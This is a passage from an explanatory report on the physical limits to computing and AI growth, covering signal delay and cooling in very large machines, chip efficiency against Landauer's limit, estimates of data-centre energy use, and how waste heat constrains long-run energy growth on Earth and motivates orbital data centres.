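Sandberg measures delay by comparing the time a signal takes to cross a machine with the time one of the machine's parts takes to complete a step. In a human brain the two times are about equal, because nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second and cross ten centimetres in a millisecond, which is roughly one cycle of a neuron.

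The human mind as a whole takes a few tenths of a second to act. Light travels 30,000 kilometres in a tenth of a second, so Sandberg takes that distance as the maximum size for a human-like mind running at human speed. A planet would fit easily within that limit, but a mind that did everything a million times faster would have to fit within 30 metres.

His main example is "Zeus", a nearly solid ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. It could not be much larger, because at a radius of about 9,760 kilometres the pressure at the centre of a solid diamond ball would start to break its chemical bonds. The processors lie in a thin layer at the surface and switch every picosecond (10⁻¹² seconds). A signal between two of them takes 0.04 seconds on average, during which each processor takes 40 billion steps. Neurons take about a millisecond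 per step, so this delay is comparable to one of more than a year in a human brain.

Delay limits how much of a system's computing can depend on distant parts, but not the total amount of computing. Brains handle this by leaving fast reactions to local circuits and slower decisions to larger networks, and Sandberg conjectures that a huge mind could add more such levels. For processors spread around the Sun at the Earth's distance, the average delay is 660 seconds. Parts that far apart would have to make most decisions on their own. They might also start to compete with one another, and internal competition is one of the conditions in Sandberg's argument that civilizations keep growing.

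### Cooling

Heat arises throughout a machine's volume but leaves only through its surface. Suppose that a sphere of radius r produces P watts in every cubic metre and can survive a temperature of T. A black surface radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units. At the largest possible size the heat produced equals the heat radiated:

(4/3)πr³P = 4πr²σT⁴, so r = 3σT⁴/P.

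Sandberg takes 1,000 K as a rough maximum temperature for machines made of molecules. At that temperature, the largest possible ball of hardware has a radius of 170 kilometres divided by P, where P is the heat it produces in watts per cubic metre. Hardware that produced one watt per cubic metre could fill a ball the size of a large asteroid. Hardware that matched the human brain, at about 15,000 watts per cubic metre, could fill a ball only 11 metres in radius.

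A colder machine needs less energy to erase each bit, but it also sheds heat more slowly. The power a surface radiates grows as T⁴ and the minimum energy per erasure grows as T, so the number of bits a machine can erase per second grows as T³. An agent that is short of energy should therefore run cold, whereas one with plenty of energy but too little surface should run hot. At 4 K, Zeus can radiate only 10¹⁰ watts, enough for 2.6 × 10³² erasures a second. Sandberg's rough figure for its speed is 10⁴⁹ operations a second, so it could erase only one bit in about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations, and almost all its computing would have to be reversible.

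A solid sphere is the worst shape for cooling. Radiators in orbit would help. Spreading the machine out would also help, but it would lengthen signal delays. Designers of ordinary supercomputers face the same conflict. In *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization*, Hein (2016) observes that packing processors closely to shorten signal times concentrates their heat, and names heat removal as one of the main challenges for supercomputers.

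### The black-hole limit

Shrinking a machine shortens the time signals take to cross it, until gravity collapses the machine into a black hole. For one kilogram this happens at a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres. Lloyd finds that the speed limit stays at 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, since the energy is the same, but the memory drops to 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits. (*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) gives the ultimate laptop 10¹⁷ bits, which is roughly the figure for the black hole, not the one-litre machine.) A signal can travel around the black hole in about the time a bit takes to flip, so communication between parts no longer delays the computation.

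No one knows whether a black hole could compute anything useful. Someone would have to encode a problem in the matter that forms it and read the answer from the radiation it gives off, which works only if the radiation carries the information out. A one-kilogram black hole would also evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, after at most about 10³² operations.

The table shows which limit each kind of machine meets first as its builders make it faster or denser.

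| Machine | Limit that binds first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Heat | Light crosses two centimetres in a fifth of a cycle at 3 gigahertz, but all the heat must leave through a few square centimetres. |
| Data centre | Heat | Many tasks can tolerate a delay of a microsecond between processors 300 metres apart, but the building must shed all the power it draws. |
| Planet-sized machine | Delay if it must think as one; heat if its parts work separately | Signals take hundredths of a second to cross it, and its volume is very large for its surface. |
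| Black-hole-density computer | Memory | It already holds all the information that Bekenstein's bound allows for its size and energy. |

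## How far present AI systems are from the limits

Heat is the first limit that chips and data centres reach, so their electricity use is a fair measure of how close AI is to the limits.

### Power and efficiency today

According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before. Their average power use was 55 gigawatts. The IEA puts their consumption at 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity demand, and it is about 0.3 per cent of total energy use.

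AI accounts for only part of data centres' electricity use, and estimates of its share differ. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, projects that electricity use will triple by 2030 in AI-optimised centres and grow by 40 per cent in conventional ones. Together with the IEA's projection of 950 terawatt-hours for all data centres in 2030, these growth rates imply that AI-optimised centres used about 170 terawatt-hours in 2025, roughly a third of the total. Tom's Hardware reports a lower estimate of about 20 per cent from the research firm Gartner, which counts AI servers but lists cooling separately. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold as of 2025 at its rated power would take about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads.

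AI probably used between 10 and 30 gigawatts of power on average in 2025. Twenty gigawatts would be a thousandth of the world's energy use and less than one eight-millionth of the power in the sunlight reaching the Earth.

Traditional data centres draw 10 to 25 megawatts, according to the IEA, while very large AI centres can draw more than 100. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the world's largest AI site and finds that the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Stargate, OpenAI's group of data centres in the United States, had 0.3 gigawatts running in April 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* projects that it will have more than 9 gigawatts by 2029.

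The usual measure of a chip's efficiency is the number of floating-point operations, such as multiplying two numbers, that it performs per joule. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, give a figure of 1.4 × 10¹² for Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time, when it works with 16-bit numbers. Each operation uses about 0.7 trillionths of a joule, enough to erase about 250 million bits at the room-temperature Landauer limit.

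### Forethought's estimate

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, estimates how much further effective compute can grow. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. The paper measures this growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, which are added when gains multiply.

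| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | How Forethought reaches the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 12 | 5 to learn as efficiently as a brain, then 4 to 10 more to surpass it |
| Chips | About 6 | From 10¹³ operations per joule to 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Energy on Earth | About 5 | AI's share of electricity grows 100-fold and total energy capture 3,000-fold |
| Energy from the whole Sun | About 9 more | Energy capture grows another billionfold |

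The total is about 23 orders of magnitude on Earth and 32 with the whole Sun.

Forethought bases its software estimate on human learning. It assumes that a brain performs 10²⁴ operations over a lifetime of learning. It projects that training "GPT-6" takes 10²⁹ operations, assuming the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 matches the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It made this projection before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If each of the model's operations is as useful as one of the brain's, the model learns 100,000 times less efficiently. A system could also learn more efficiently than a brain, since people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution is a blind search. Forethought therefore adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for better data and algorithms, based on Davidson and Houlden (2025). The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

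This is the weakest line of the estimate because its range spans a factor of a million and no physical law sets either end. The first five orders of magnitude also depend on a guess about how many operations a brain performs. If it performs ten times as many as Forethought assumes, those five orders of magnitude fall to four.

For chips, Forethought divides the 3 × 10²⁰ bits that one joule can erase by ten erasures per operation, which gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one loses eight bits, and Forethought allows a little more for intermediate steps. Today's chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, 6.5 orders of magnitude below that limit.

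Ten erasures is too few for ordinary circuits. Ho and colleagues describe a multiplier for 4-bit numbers that contains 16 AND gates and 12 adders. With random inputs, an AND gate loses 1.19 bits, so the AND gates alone would lose about 19 bits. To get down to ten, designers would have to run the inner steps reversibly and erase only the inputs. Designers who could do that could also keep the inputs and erase nothing. The ceiling for ordinary circuits is therefore lower than Forethought's, probably by a factor of 10 to 100, and reversible circuits have no known ceiling.

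For its energy estimate, Forethought assumes that AI uses 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity and could use 10 to 30 per cent. According to the 2025 figures above, AI's share is nearer 0.3 to 0.5 per cent, so on that assumption it could still grow 20- to 100-fold. The 3,000-fold growth in energy capture would take about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, ignoring the effects of waste heat on the planet.

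Forethought labels the work a rough research note, shared for feedback, and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. It sets human constraints aside and warns that regulation or diminishing returns could slow progress long before any physical limit does. Even as a rough guide, though, the estimate matters for the limit claim. Only 5 of the 23 orders of magnitude on Earth come from using more energy. If the software figure is even half right, an AI system with a fixed energy supply could still multiply its effective compute a millionfold. (Whether it would become correspondingly more capable is a separate question.)

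### The room left in present chip technology

Forethought takes one part of its chip estimate, about two orders of magnitude within present technology, from Ho and colleagues. They modelled CMOS, the type of transistor circuit in nearly all of today's processors, and found that most of the unavoidable energy goes into switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = QN + CLNV².

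Q is the energy of one switch, N the number of switches per operation, C the capacitance of each metre of wire, L the average length of a wire, and V the voltage. Ho and colleagues put Q between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules, about 10 to 350 times Landauer's limit, because a bit held at the limit would be too unreliable. They put N between 30 and 3,000 for an operation on 4-bit numbers.

They drew random values from such ranges and obtained a typical maximum of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule for 4-bit numbers. The size of a multiplication circuit grows roughly as the square of the number of bits, so the maximum for 16-bit numbers is 2.9 × 10¹⁴, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation either way gives a range of about 40 to 1,000 times. According to earlier work they cite, the efficiency of graphics chips like the H100 has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a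 207-fold gain would take 21 years.

The estimate does not cover reversible circuits, optical connections or chips that compute inside their memory. Systems that use these technologies could therefore exceed this limit without violating any physical law.

### Stiefel and Coggan's argument

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that superintelligence is highly unlikely on current computer architectures because it would need far more energy than any country has. They estimate its power use as

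E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s.

- E_brain is the power of one human brain, which they put at 12 watts.
- f is how many times more energy a computer uses than a brain for the same computation. They use 2.7 × 10¹³.
- G is the number of people the system must match together, 8 billion.
- s is how far it must surpass them. They use 3, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's.

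The result is 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, or two per cent of the Sun's output. If the system has to surpass only one person, G is 1 and the power falls to 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, still about 50 times the world's energy use.

Most of this comes from f, the ratio of the energy needed to simulate a brain to the energy a real brain uses. Stiefel and Coggan estimated f from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Its supercomputer drew 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity in 10 million neurons. Scaled up to a human brain, simulating one second would take 7.7 × 10¹³ joules, compared with 12 joules in a real brain. The ratio of those two figures is about 6.4 × 10¹², so the f in their equation is four times too high by their own numbers. Even with that correction, the version of superintelligence that surpasses one person would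 still need about 12 times the world's energy use.

Better hardware makes a larger difference. The Blue Brain machine performed about 5.4 × 10⁹ operations per joule, and the H100 performs about 260 times as many. Chips at the efficiency ceiling that Ho and colleagues estimate would perform 207 times as many as the H100. If the simulation could work with 16-bit numbers and keep such chips busy, the one-person version would need about 4 gigawatts, less than half of what Epoch AI projects for Stargate. The version that surpasses all of humanity would still need about 200 times as much power as the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

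These calculations still assume that a machine must simulate a brain to match its work. Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine need not copy a brain's structure, but they argue that it must do the same amount of computation, and that even a thousandfold saving from leaving out biological detail would not be enough.

Sandberg had already answered a similar argument, in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, from the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who estimated that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts. Sandberg replied that a person and a machine do not necessarily need the same energy for the same mental task. A detailed standard model of a neuron takes 1,200 operations to simulate one millisecond, while a simpler one takes 13 and may behave well enough. The level at which a system does the work matters more. A person takes about an hour to sort a list of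 a thousand items, using billions of neurons, whereas a computer does it almost instantly because it works on the list directly.

Present AI systems offer a test of whether Stiefel and Coggan's f is the energy needed to match a brain's work. If it were, 20 gigawatts would be enough to match about 0.006 per cent of a human brain or, by their scaling, 6 per cent of a mouse brain. That fraction would have to account for everything that all the world's AI systems do. According to the IEA, people now use these systems for work that includes reasoning and agentic tasks, in which a system carries out many steps towards a goal. Kauf's charts put the energy for a simple text query below 0.4 watt-hours, which a human brain uses in about a minute, and for an agentic query in the tens of watt-hours, which a brain uses in a few hours.

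Stiefel and Coggan say that success in limited domains is not human intelligence, and that building a footpath takes more computation than any 2023 AI system could manage. The second claim may still hold for some physical skills. But AI systems can write a page of text, which no fraction of a mouse's brain can do, so f must greatly overstate the energy needed for at least some intellectual work.

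### A brain and a chip compared

A fairer comparison needs an estimate of how much useful computation a brain does. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a best guess of 10¹⁵ operations a second, from a 2020 report by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies AI risk. An H100 performs about as many operations a second but draws 700 watts, compared with the brain's 20.

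| | Operations per joule | Compared with the H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain supercomputer | 5.4 × 10⁹ | 1/260 |
| H100, 16-bit numbers | 1.4 × 10¹² | 1 |
| Human brain, on Carlsmith's best guess | 5 × 10¹³ | 35 |
| Ceiling for present chip technology, 16-bit numbers (Ho and colleagues) | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 207 |
| Landauer's limit at ten erasures per operation, 8-bit numbers (Forethought) | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 20 million |

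On these figures the brain is ahead by a factor of 35, and present chip technology could overtake it. But this result depends on a guess about how many operations the brain performs each second. Carlsmith's higher estimate of 10¹⁶ would put the brain 350 times ahead, a gap too large for present technology to close on the central estimate. Sandberg cites a median of 10¹⁸ from a collection of published estimates, which would put the brain 35,000 times ahead.

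The brain is also far from the physical limit. On Carlsmith's best guess, it uses about 7 million times as much energy per operation as Landauer's limit requires to erase one bit at body temperature. In one estimate, Sandberg counts only the information that neurons lose when they fire, about one bit per neuron per spike, and finds that the brain uses some 11 orders of magnitude more energy than Landauer's limit requires.

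### Distant ceilings and present shortages

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that physical limits will eventually stop economic growth, but they think these limits are too distant to prevent AI from causing "explosive growth" this century. They define explosive growth as world output rising by at least 30 per cent in a year.

By one estimate, the Earth could support 10¹⁷ AI workers, about ten million times the present human population. The estimate takes 10⁴⁰ operations a year to be physically feasible on Earth and allows about 10²³ a year for each simulated brain. Even if every worker needed as much energy as a person uses today, there would still be room for growth by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

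The figure of 10⁴⁰ is generous, because reaching it with all the sunlight that reaches the Earth would still require about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. That is above the ceiling for present chip technology with 16-bit numbers, but below the ceiling for 4-bit numbers and far below Landauer's limit. The second calculation does not depend on better chips. If energy use grew in step with output at 30 per cent a year, it would take about 35 years to grow 8,700-fold and equal the sunlight reaching the Earth. The ceiling therefore leaves room for explosive growth to begin and last for decades, as Erdil and Besiroglu claim. It would also end such growth within a lifetime unless the economy came to produce more with each joule or used energy from beyond the Earth.

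A different kind of obstacle holds AI back today. The IEA reports shortages of grid connections, gas turbines and advanced chips. It expects high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to remain in short supply until at least the end of 2027. Because of these shortages, its projection for 2030 has hardly changed since 2025, even though the largest technology companies' capital spending passed $400 billion in 2025 and the IEA expects it to rise by another 75 per cent in 2026.

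Some data-centre developers in the United States plan to avoid the queues for grid connections by generating their own electricity from gas. The IEA calculates that a reliable supply would require 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the site's demand. The developers would also need turbines, for which orders rose by 70 per cent in 2025.

These shortages limit the speed of growth, but they do not mean that the world is running out of energy. Kauf's timeline of the bottlenecks runs to about six years, the time it takes to build factories, power lines and power stations. If data centres do reach 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, their average draw will be 108 gigawatts, about half of one per cent of the energy the world uses now. Computing hardware also costs more than the energy to run it. Ho and colleagues estimated that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and used about $3,000 of electricity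 over five years.

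## How long growth on Earth can last, and the waste-heat limit

The physical limits on energy use are far above the level at which shortages slow AI today, but with steady growth, energy use would exceed what the sunlight reaching the Earth and the deuterium in seawater could supply within centuries. On Earth, the heat released by using that energy could stop growth before the supply ran out.

### The time to a ceiling

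Suppose that energy use starts at P₀ and grows at a constant rate r. After t years it is

P = P₀e^(rt).

It reaches a ceiling C when P₀e^(rt) = C. Taking logarithms gives

t = ln(C/P₀) / r.

The ceiling appears only inside the logarithm, so its size matters little. Raising it a thousandfold adds ln 1000 = 6.9 to the numerator, and growth lasts 6.9/r years longer. That is 345 years at two per cent growth and 46 years at fifteen per cent. The growth rate matters much more, because halving it doubles the time. (Here r is a continuous rate. For a rate quoted year on year, ln(1 + r) replaces r, which makes the times slightly longer.)

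A stock runs out when total use to date equals its size R. Adding up the use over t years gives (P₀/r)(e^(rt) − 1), so

t = ln(1 + rR/P₀) / r.

At the present rate of energy use, the deuterium in seawater would last 25 billion years. If energy use grew by three per cent a year, it would last about 680 years, and at fifteen per cent, 147 years. The last doubling of energy use would use up half of it, and at fifteen per cent growth that doubling takes less than five years.

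### Five ceilings at fifteen per cent growth

Nachtrieb and Smith apply these formulas to five ceilings, starting from the 633 EJ a year the world uses now. They write the time to reach each ceiling as k/r, where k is the logarithm in the formula. The table gives the years calculated from their values of k.

| Ceiling | k at 15% growth | Years at 1% | Years at 3% | Years at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
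| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 9.1 | 910 | 300 | 61 |
| Waste heat brings the Earth's surface to 373 K, the boiling point of water | 10.0 | 1,000 | 330 | 67 |
| Deuterium in seawater runs out | 22.0 | 1,930 | 680 | 147 |
| All the Sun's output | 30.6 | 3,060 | 1,020 | 204 |
| Growth would need a frontier moving faster than light | 35.5 | 4,360 | 1,340 | 237 |

Their main figures are 67 years until energy use reaches the heat limit and about 200 until it matches the Sun's full output. They call solar collection in space "the obvious next step" if AI's energy demand keeps growing. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that has applied to put data centres in orbit.

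The arithmetic is sound, but the calculation applies the growth rate of data centres to the world's total energy use. Data-centre capacity has grown by fifteen per cent a year over the last five years, while total energy use grew by 2.14 per cent a year between 1964 and 2024, according to the paper's own figures. Data centres used about 1.5 EJ in 2024, so at fifteen per cent a year they would need ln(633/1.5)/0.15 = 40 years to match the 633 EJ the whole world uses today. Adding those 40 years means energy use would reach the heat limit in about 107 years instead of 67, and the Sun's full output in about 244 instead of 204. The rest of the economy hardly changes these dates, because at two per cent a year it would grow about eightfold in 107 years, while the heat limit is some 22,000 times present use.

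Nachtrieb and Smith also expect AI's electricity use to equal the rest of the world's by about 2050. That date is roughly right if the rest of the world's use stays constant. If it keeps growing at 2.89 per cent a year, the rate they give for electricity, the date is closer to 2059.

They also run a simulation in which AI's energy demand grows at fifteen per cent a year and all other demand at two. Fusion plants on Earth burn deuterium until the supply runs out in 2200, long after the heat limit is reached. In the final year, the world would use about 2.4 × 10¹² EJ, or 430,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth in a year. To shed that much heat, the planet would have to radiate at about 7,000 K, hotter than the surface of the Sun. Nobody could burn the oceans' deuterium on Earth at that rate, so the third line of the table is not a real deadline for a growing economy that stays on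 Earth.

*The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a post on DSHR's Blog, correctly objects that 67 years is too generous because people would die long before the surface boiled. The post also suggests adding the energy needed to build data centres, because it assumes the modelled demand is theirs alone, but the 633 EJ already covers the whole economy.

### How waste heat warms a planet

The Earth keeps a steady temperature by radiating as much power into space as it absorbs from the Sun. If people release extra heat at the surface, the planet warms until its radiation balances the new total. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, describe the balance for each square metre of the surface:

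(S/4)(1 − A) + Q = τσT⁴.

- S is the sunlight falling on a square metre that faces the Sun, about 1,360 watts. The factor of 4 spreads it over the whole globe.
- A is the albedo, the fraction of sunlight that the planet reflects, about 0.3.
- Q is the heat that technology adds.
- T is the surface temperature in kelvin, now about 288 K, and σ is the constant from the law of thermal radiation.
- τ is the share of the surface's radiation that, in effect, escapes to space. For the Earth it is about 0.61, because greenhouse gases send much of the heat back down.

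Without Q, the left side is 238 watts per square metre. Dividing the equation by the same equation without Q gives

T/T₀ = (1 + Q/238)^(1/4),

where T₀ is the temperature before the extra heat. To warm the Earth by 3 K, from 288 K to 291 K, technology would have to add

Q = 238 × [(291/288)⁴ − 1] = 10 watts per square metre.

At 10 watts per square metre, waste heat over the Earth's 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres would total 5.1 × 10¹⁵ watts, some 250 times present energy use. Present use adds about 0.04 watts per square metre, enough to warm the planet by roughly a hundredth of a degree, while greenhouse gases from human activity add 2.7 watts per square metre.

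This calculation leaves out climate feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and water. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 watts per square metre, and a common central estimate of the eventual warming is 3 K. If waste heat has the same effect per watt, 3.7 watts per square metre of it, or about 95 times present use, would be enough to cause 3 K of warming. A climate simulation that Balbi and Lingam cite also gave more warming than their equation, though by a smaller margin than this estimate implies. It gave 0.44 to 0.54 K in regions where the equation gives 0.36 K.

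The next table applies both formulas to a range of thresholds. All but the first line leave out feedbacks.

| Warming | Added heat (W per square metre) | Multiple of present use | Years at 2% | Years at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 K, with feedbacks | 3.7 | 95 | 230 | 30 |
| 3 K | 10 | 250 | 280 | 37 |
| 6 K | 20 | 520 | 310 | 42 |
| 12 K | 42 | 1,070 | 350 | 47 |
| 42 K | 172 | 4,400 | 420 | 56 |
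| 85 K, surface boils | 432 | 11,000 | 465 | 62 |

Balbi and Lingam choose a rise of 6 K because global biodiversity might collapse after a rapid rise of that size, according to one set of ecological models. They choose 42 K because a surface at about 330 K could begin losing its water to space. At a rise of 12 K, heat stress could make large parts of the planet uninhabitable for humans.

The last line can also be used to check Nachtrieb and Smith's heat limit. Their k of 10.0 matches a starting temperature of 255 K, which is the Earth's temperature as seen from space. It is lower than the surface temperature because much of the Earth's radiation leaves from cold air high in the atmosphere. But their limit is a surface temperature, so the calculation should start from the surface's 288 K. This correction lowers k to 9.3 and shortens the time to reach the limit from 67 years to 62.

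Balbi and Lingam conclude that with one per cent annual growth in energy use, a planet like the Earth loses habitable conditions within about 1,000 years. They count from around 1800, when the world used some 6,000 terawatt-hours a year. Their equation then gives about 970 years to reach 6 K of warming and nearly 1,200 to reach 42 K. Starting from present energy use, it gives about 630 and 840 years.

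Another of their results looks wrong. They put the highest Kardashev level that a planet-bound civilization can reach at 0.85 to 0.9. On the decimal scale this is 3 × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ watts, or 0.6 to 2 watts per square metre, which by their own equation would warm the planet by less than 1 K. They may have mixed up units. Astronomers often give the edges of a star's habitable zone as multiples of the sunlight the Earth receives, and treating those multiples as watts per square metre reproduces the range. The heat that brings the surface to 330 K corresponds to a level of about 1.1.

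### Which energy adds heat

Burning coal, splitting uranium and fusing deuterium all release energy that would otherwise have stayed stored, so all of their heat adds to what the surface already receives. (Coal also adds carbon dioxide, which at present warms the planet far more than the heat does.) Sunlight that falls on dark ground, by contrast, becomes heat whether or not anyone uses it first. A solar panel there delays the heat and moves it to wherever someone uses the electricity, but the total stays the same. Wind and water power also run on energy that the Sun has already delivered.

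Panels do add heat when they are darker than whatever they cover, because they absorb light that the Earth would have reflected. If panels with albedo Aₛ collect a power P, the added heat is

Qₛ = P(A − Aₛ)/(1 − Aₛ).

Perfectly black panels over ground of average albedo add 0.3 joules of heat for each joule they collect, and panels that reflect a tenth of the light add 0.22. At best, black panels let an economy use about 3.3 times as much power for the same warming. At a growth rate r, this delays the waste-heat limit by ln(1/0.3)/r years, which is 60 years at two per cent growth and 8 at fifteen.

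The formula gives a best case because it counts all the absorbed light as useful. A black panel that turns a fifth of the light into electricity adds 1.5 joules of heat for each joule of electricity. A nuclear plant that converts a third of its heat into electricity adds 3 joules. Covering the whole Earth with black panels would warm it by about 27 K.

Hein and Rudelle (2020), in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, assume that economic growth must stop when waste heat and greenhouse gases together have warmed the Earth by 7 K above pre-industrial temperatures. If greenhouse gases cause 2 K of that warming, waste heat can cause the other 5 K, which in their model allows about 400 times the energy used in 2017. The limit falls to about 160 times if greenhouse gases cause 5 K. Their model omits the climate feedbacks described above, and including them would cut both figures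 by more than half. They conclude that economic output growing at two per cent a year would reach its limit within four or five centuries even with abundant fusion, unless output can grow without using more energy.

Without fusion or power from space, the energy supply would probably be much smaller. One estimate is that solar, wind, water and biomass power could supply 200,000 to 1 million terawatt-hours a year, roughly one to six times present energy use. Competing uses of land set this limit, so a society that gave energy higher priority could exceed it.

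Another option is to let in less sunlight. Blocking two per cent of it would allow about 120 times present energy use at the same temperature. Hein and Rudelle cite an estimate that the space mirrors needed for this would weigh around ten million tonnes. This option is also limited, because with today's atmosphere and surface temperature the Earth radiates only 238 watts per square metre. Even if people blocked all the sunlight, they could release no more than that without warming the planet, which is about 6,000 times present use.

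### Half a century of forecasts

The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko raised the problem in the 1960s. In a 1969 paper that Balbi and Lingam quote, he wrote that at the growth rate of the time, heat from human energy use would be comparable to the energy arriving from the Sun in less than two hundred years.

In 1975 the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner calculated that the world would reach the waste-heat limit around 2050. He took 1 K as the most warming people should accept, put the corresponding power at 2.1 × 10¹⁵ watts, and assumed that energy use would grow by seven per cent a year, as it then did in Western economies. At that rate, the world would have used about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ watts in 2024, 17 times what it actually used.

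Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications*, repeated the calculation with newer data. They found average growth of 2.6 per cent a year since 1850 and 2.0 per cent since 1975. They also allowed 12 K of warming instead of 1 K. With non-solar energy, the world would reach that limit in 2290 at the faster rate and in 2370 at the slower one. At von Hoerner's seven per cent, the date would be about 2120. Most of the difference between the old and new forecasts therefore comes from the lower growth rate rather than the higher temperature limit.

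*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) notes that humanity's energy supply had doubled in 30 years. At that pace, it would take about 400 years to equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth.

These calculations prove that growth at a constant rate must end, because any positive r gives a finite t, but they give no reason to expect the rate to stay constant. Mullan and Haqq-Misra show that an S-shaped curve also fits the record since 1850 adequately. Their curve levels off at 6.3 × 10¹³ watts, about three times present use, and never comes near the heat limit. They chose that level arbitrarily, to illustrate that the past record cannot show whether growth will continue exponentially or level off. If energy use instead grew by a fixed amount each year, equal to two per cent of today's use, it would take more than 12,000 years to reach 250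 times today's level, compared with 280 years under exponential growth of two per cent a year.

Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that if computing keeps growing exponentially, heat will be the main bottleneck for AI "in the coming decades", ahead of data and capital, but they give no figures. The world's data centres drew an average of 55 gigawatts in 2025, which adds about a ten-thousandth of a watt of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. Their power use would have to grow 34,000-fold for them alone to warm the Earth by 3 K, with feedbacks included. At 15% a year, that would take more than 70 years. Waste heat already warms some large, dense cities noticeably, but it will become a planetary limit this century only if AI's energy use keeps growing at about its current rate for nearly all of that time.

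### Computing in orbit

Balbi and Lingam see three broad outcomes for a species whose energy use grows exponentially: it overheats its planet, stops growing, or moves its energy use into space. The third requires using the energy in space as well as collecting it there because, as Hein and Rudelle note, power beamed down to the Earth becomes heat here, like any other energy added to the planet. Computing suits working in space better than most industries do, because satellites can send the results down by radio or laser while nearly all the heat stays in space.

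Several companies now plan to move computing into space, for more immediate reasons than planetary heat. In November 2025 Google published *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), which works backwards from a future in which most AI computing happens in space. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to one million data-centre satellites. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the company called the system a first step towards a Kardashev II civilization. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) reports that SpaceX plans 100 gigawatts of AI computing capacity a year, that Blue Origin has applied for 51,600 satellites, and that the Chinese company Adaspace has similar plans.

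SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) bases its case for orbital data centres on abundant solar energy and radiative cooling. The FCC has since approved the constellation, called Starmind. According to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, SpaceX loses the licence unless its first satellite is working by 25 November 2033. A million satellites drawing their peak of 250 kilowatts each would use 250 gigawatts, just over one per cent of the world's present energy use. Releasing that much heat on the ground would warm the Earth by less than a thousandth of a degree, so for now the practical attraction of orbit is avoiding shortages of power, land and permits.

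Although space is cold, a satellite can shed heat only by radiating it, because there is no air or water to carry the heat away. A perfectly black surface at 300 K radiates σT⁴ = 459 watts per square metre, and a realistic coating radiates about 90 per cent of that. A flat panel radiates from both sides, so each square metre of panel sheds about 830 watts. Shedding one gigawatt therefore requires about 1.2 square kilometres of panel.

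A hotter radiator can be much smaller, because the power it emits per unit area rises with the fourth power of its temperature. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) cites a claim by Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, that AI chips are designed to run at 370 K. At that temperature, half a square kilometre of radiator is enough to shed a gigawatt. Solar panels that convert 30 per cent of sunlight would need 2.4 square kilometres to produce that gigawatt, so the radiator need not be the largest part of the satellite.

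These figures assume that the radiator absorbs no outside heat. Near the Earth it also absorbs sunlight, light reflected from clouds, and the planet's own infrared glow. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) calculates that the radiator's area must grow by 25 per cent if this absorbed heat offsets a fifth of what it emits, and by 67 per cent if it offsets two-fifths. SpaceX would turn its radiators edge-on to the Sun. New Atlas gives their area as 110 square metres per satellite. Radiators of that size could shed the peak 250 kilowatts only at about 385 K, somewhat hotter than Musk's figure.

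Some designs are more conservative. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) proposes a six-square-metre panel that would shed only 2 kilowatts of heat while keeping the electronics at about 80 °C. An ideal panel of that size and temperature would shed more than 10 kilowatts.

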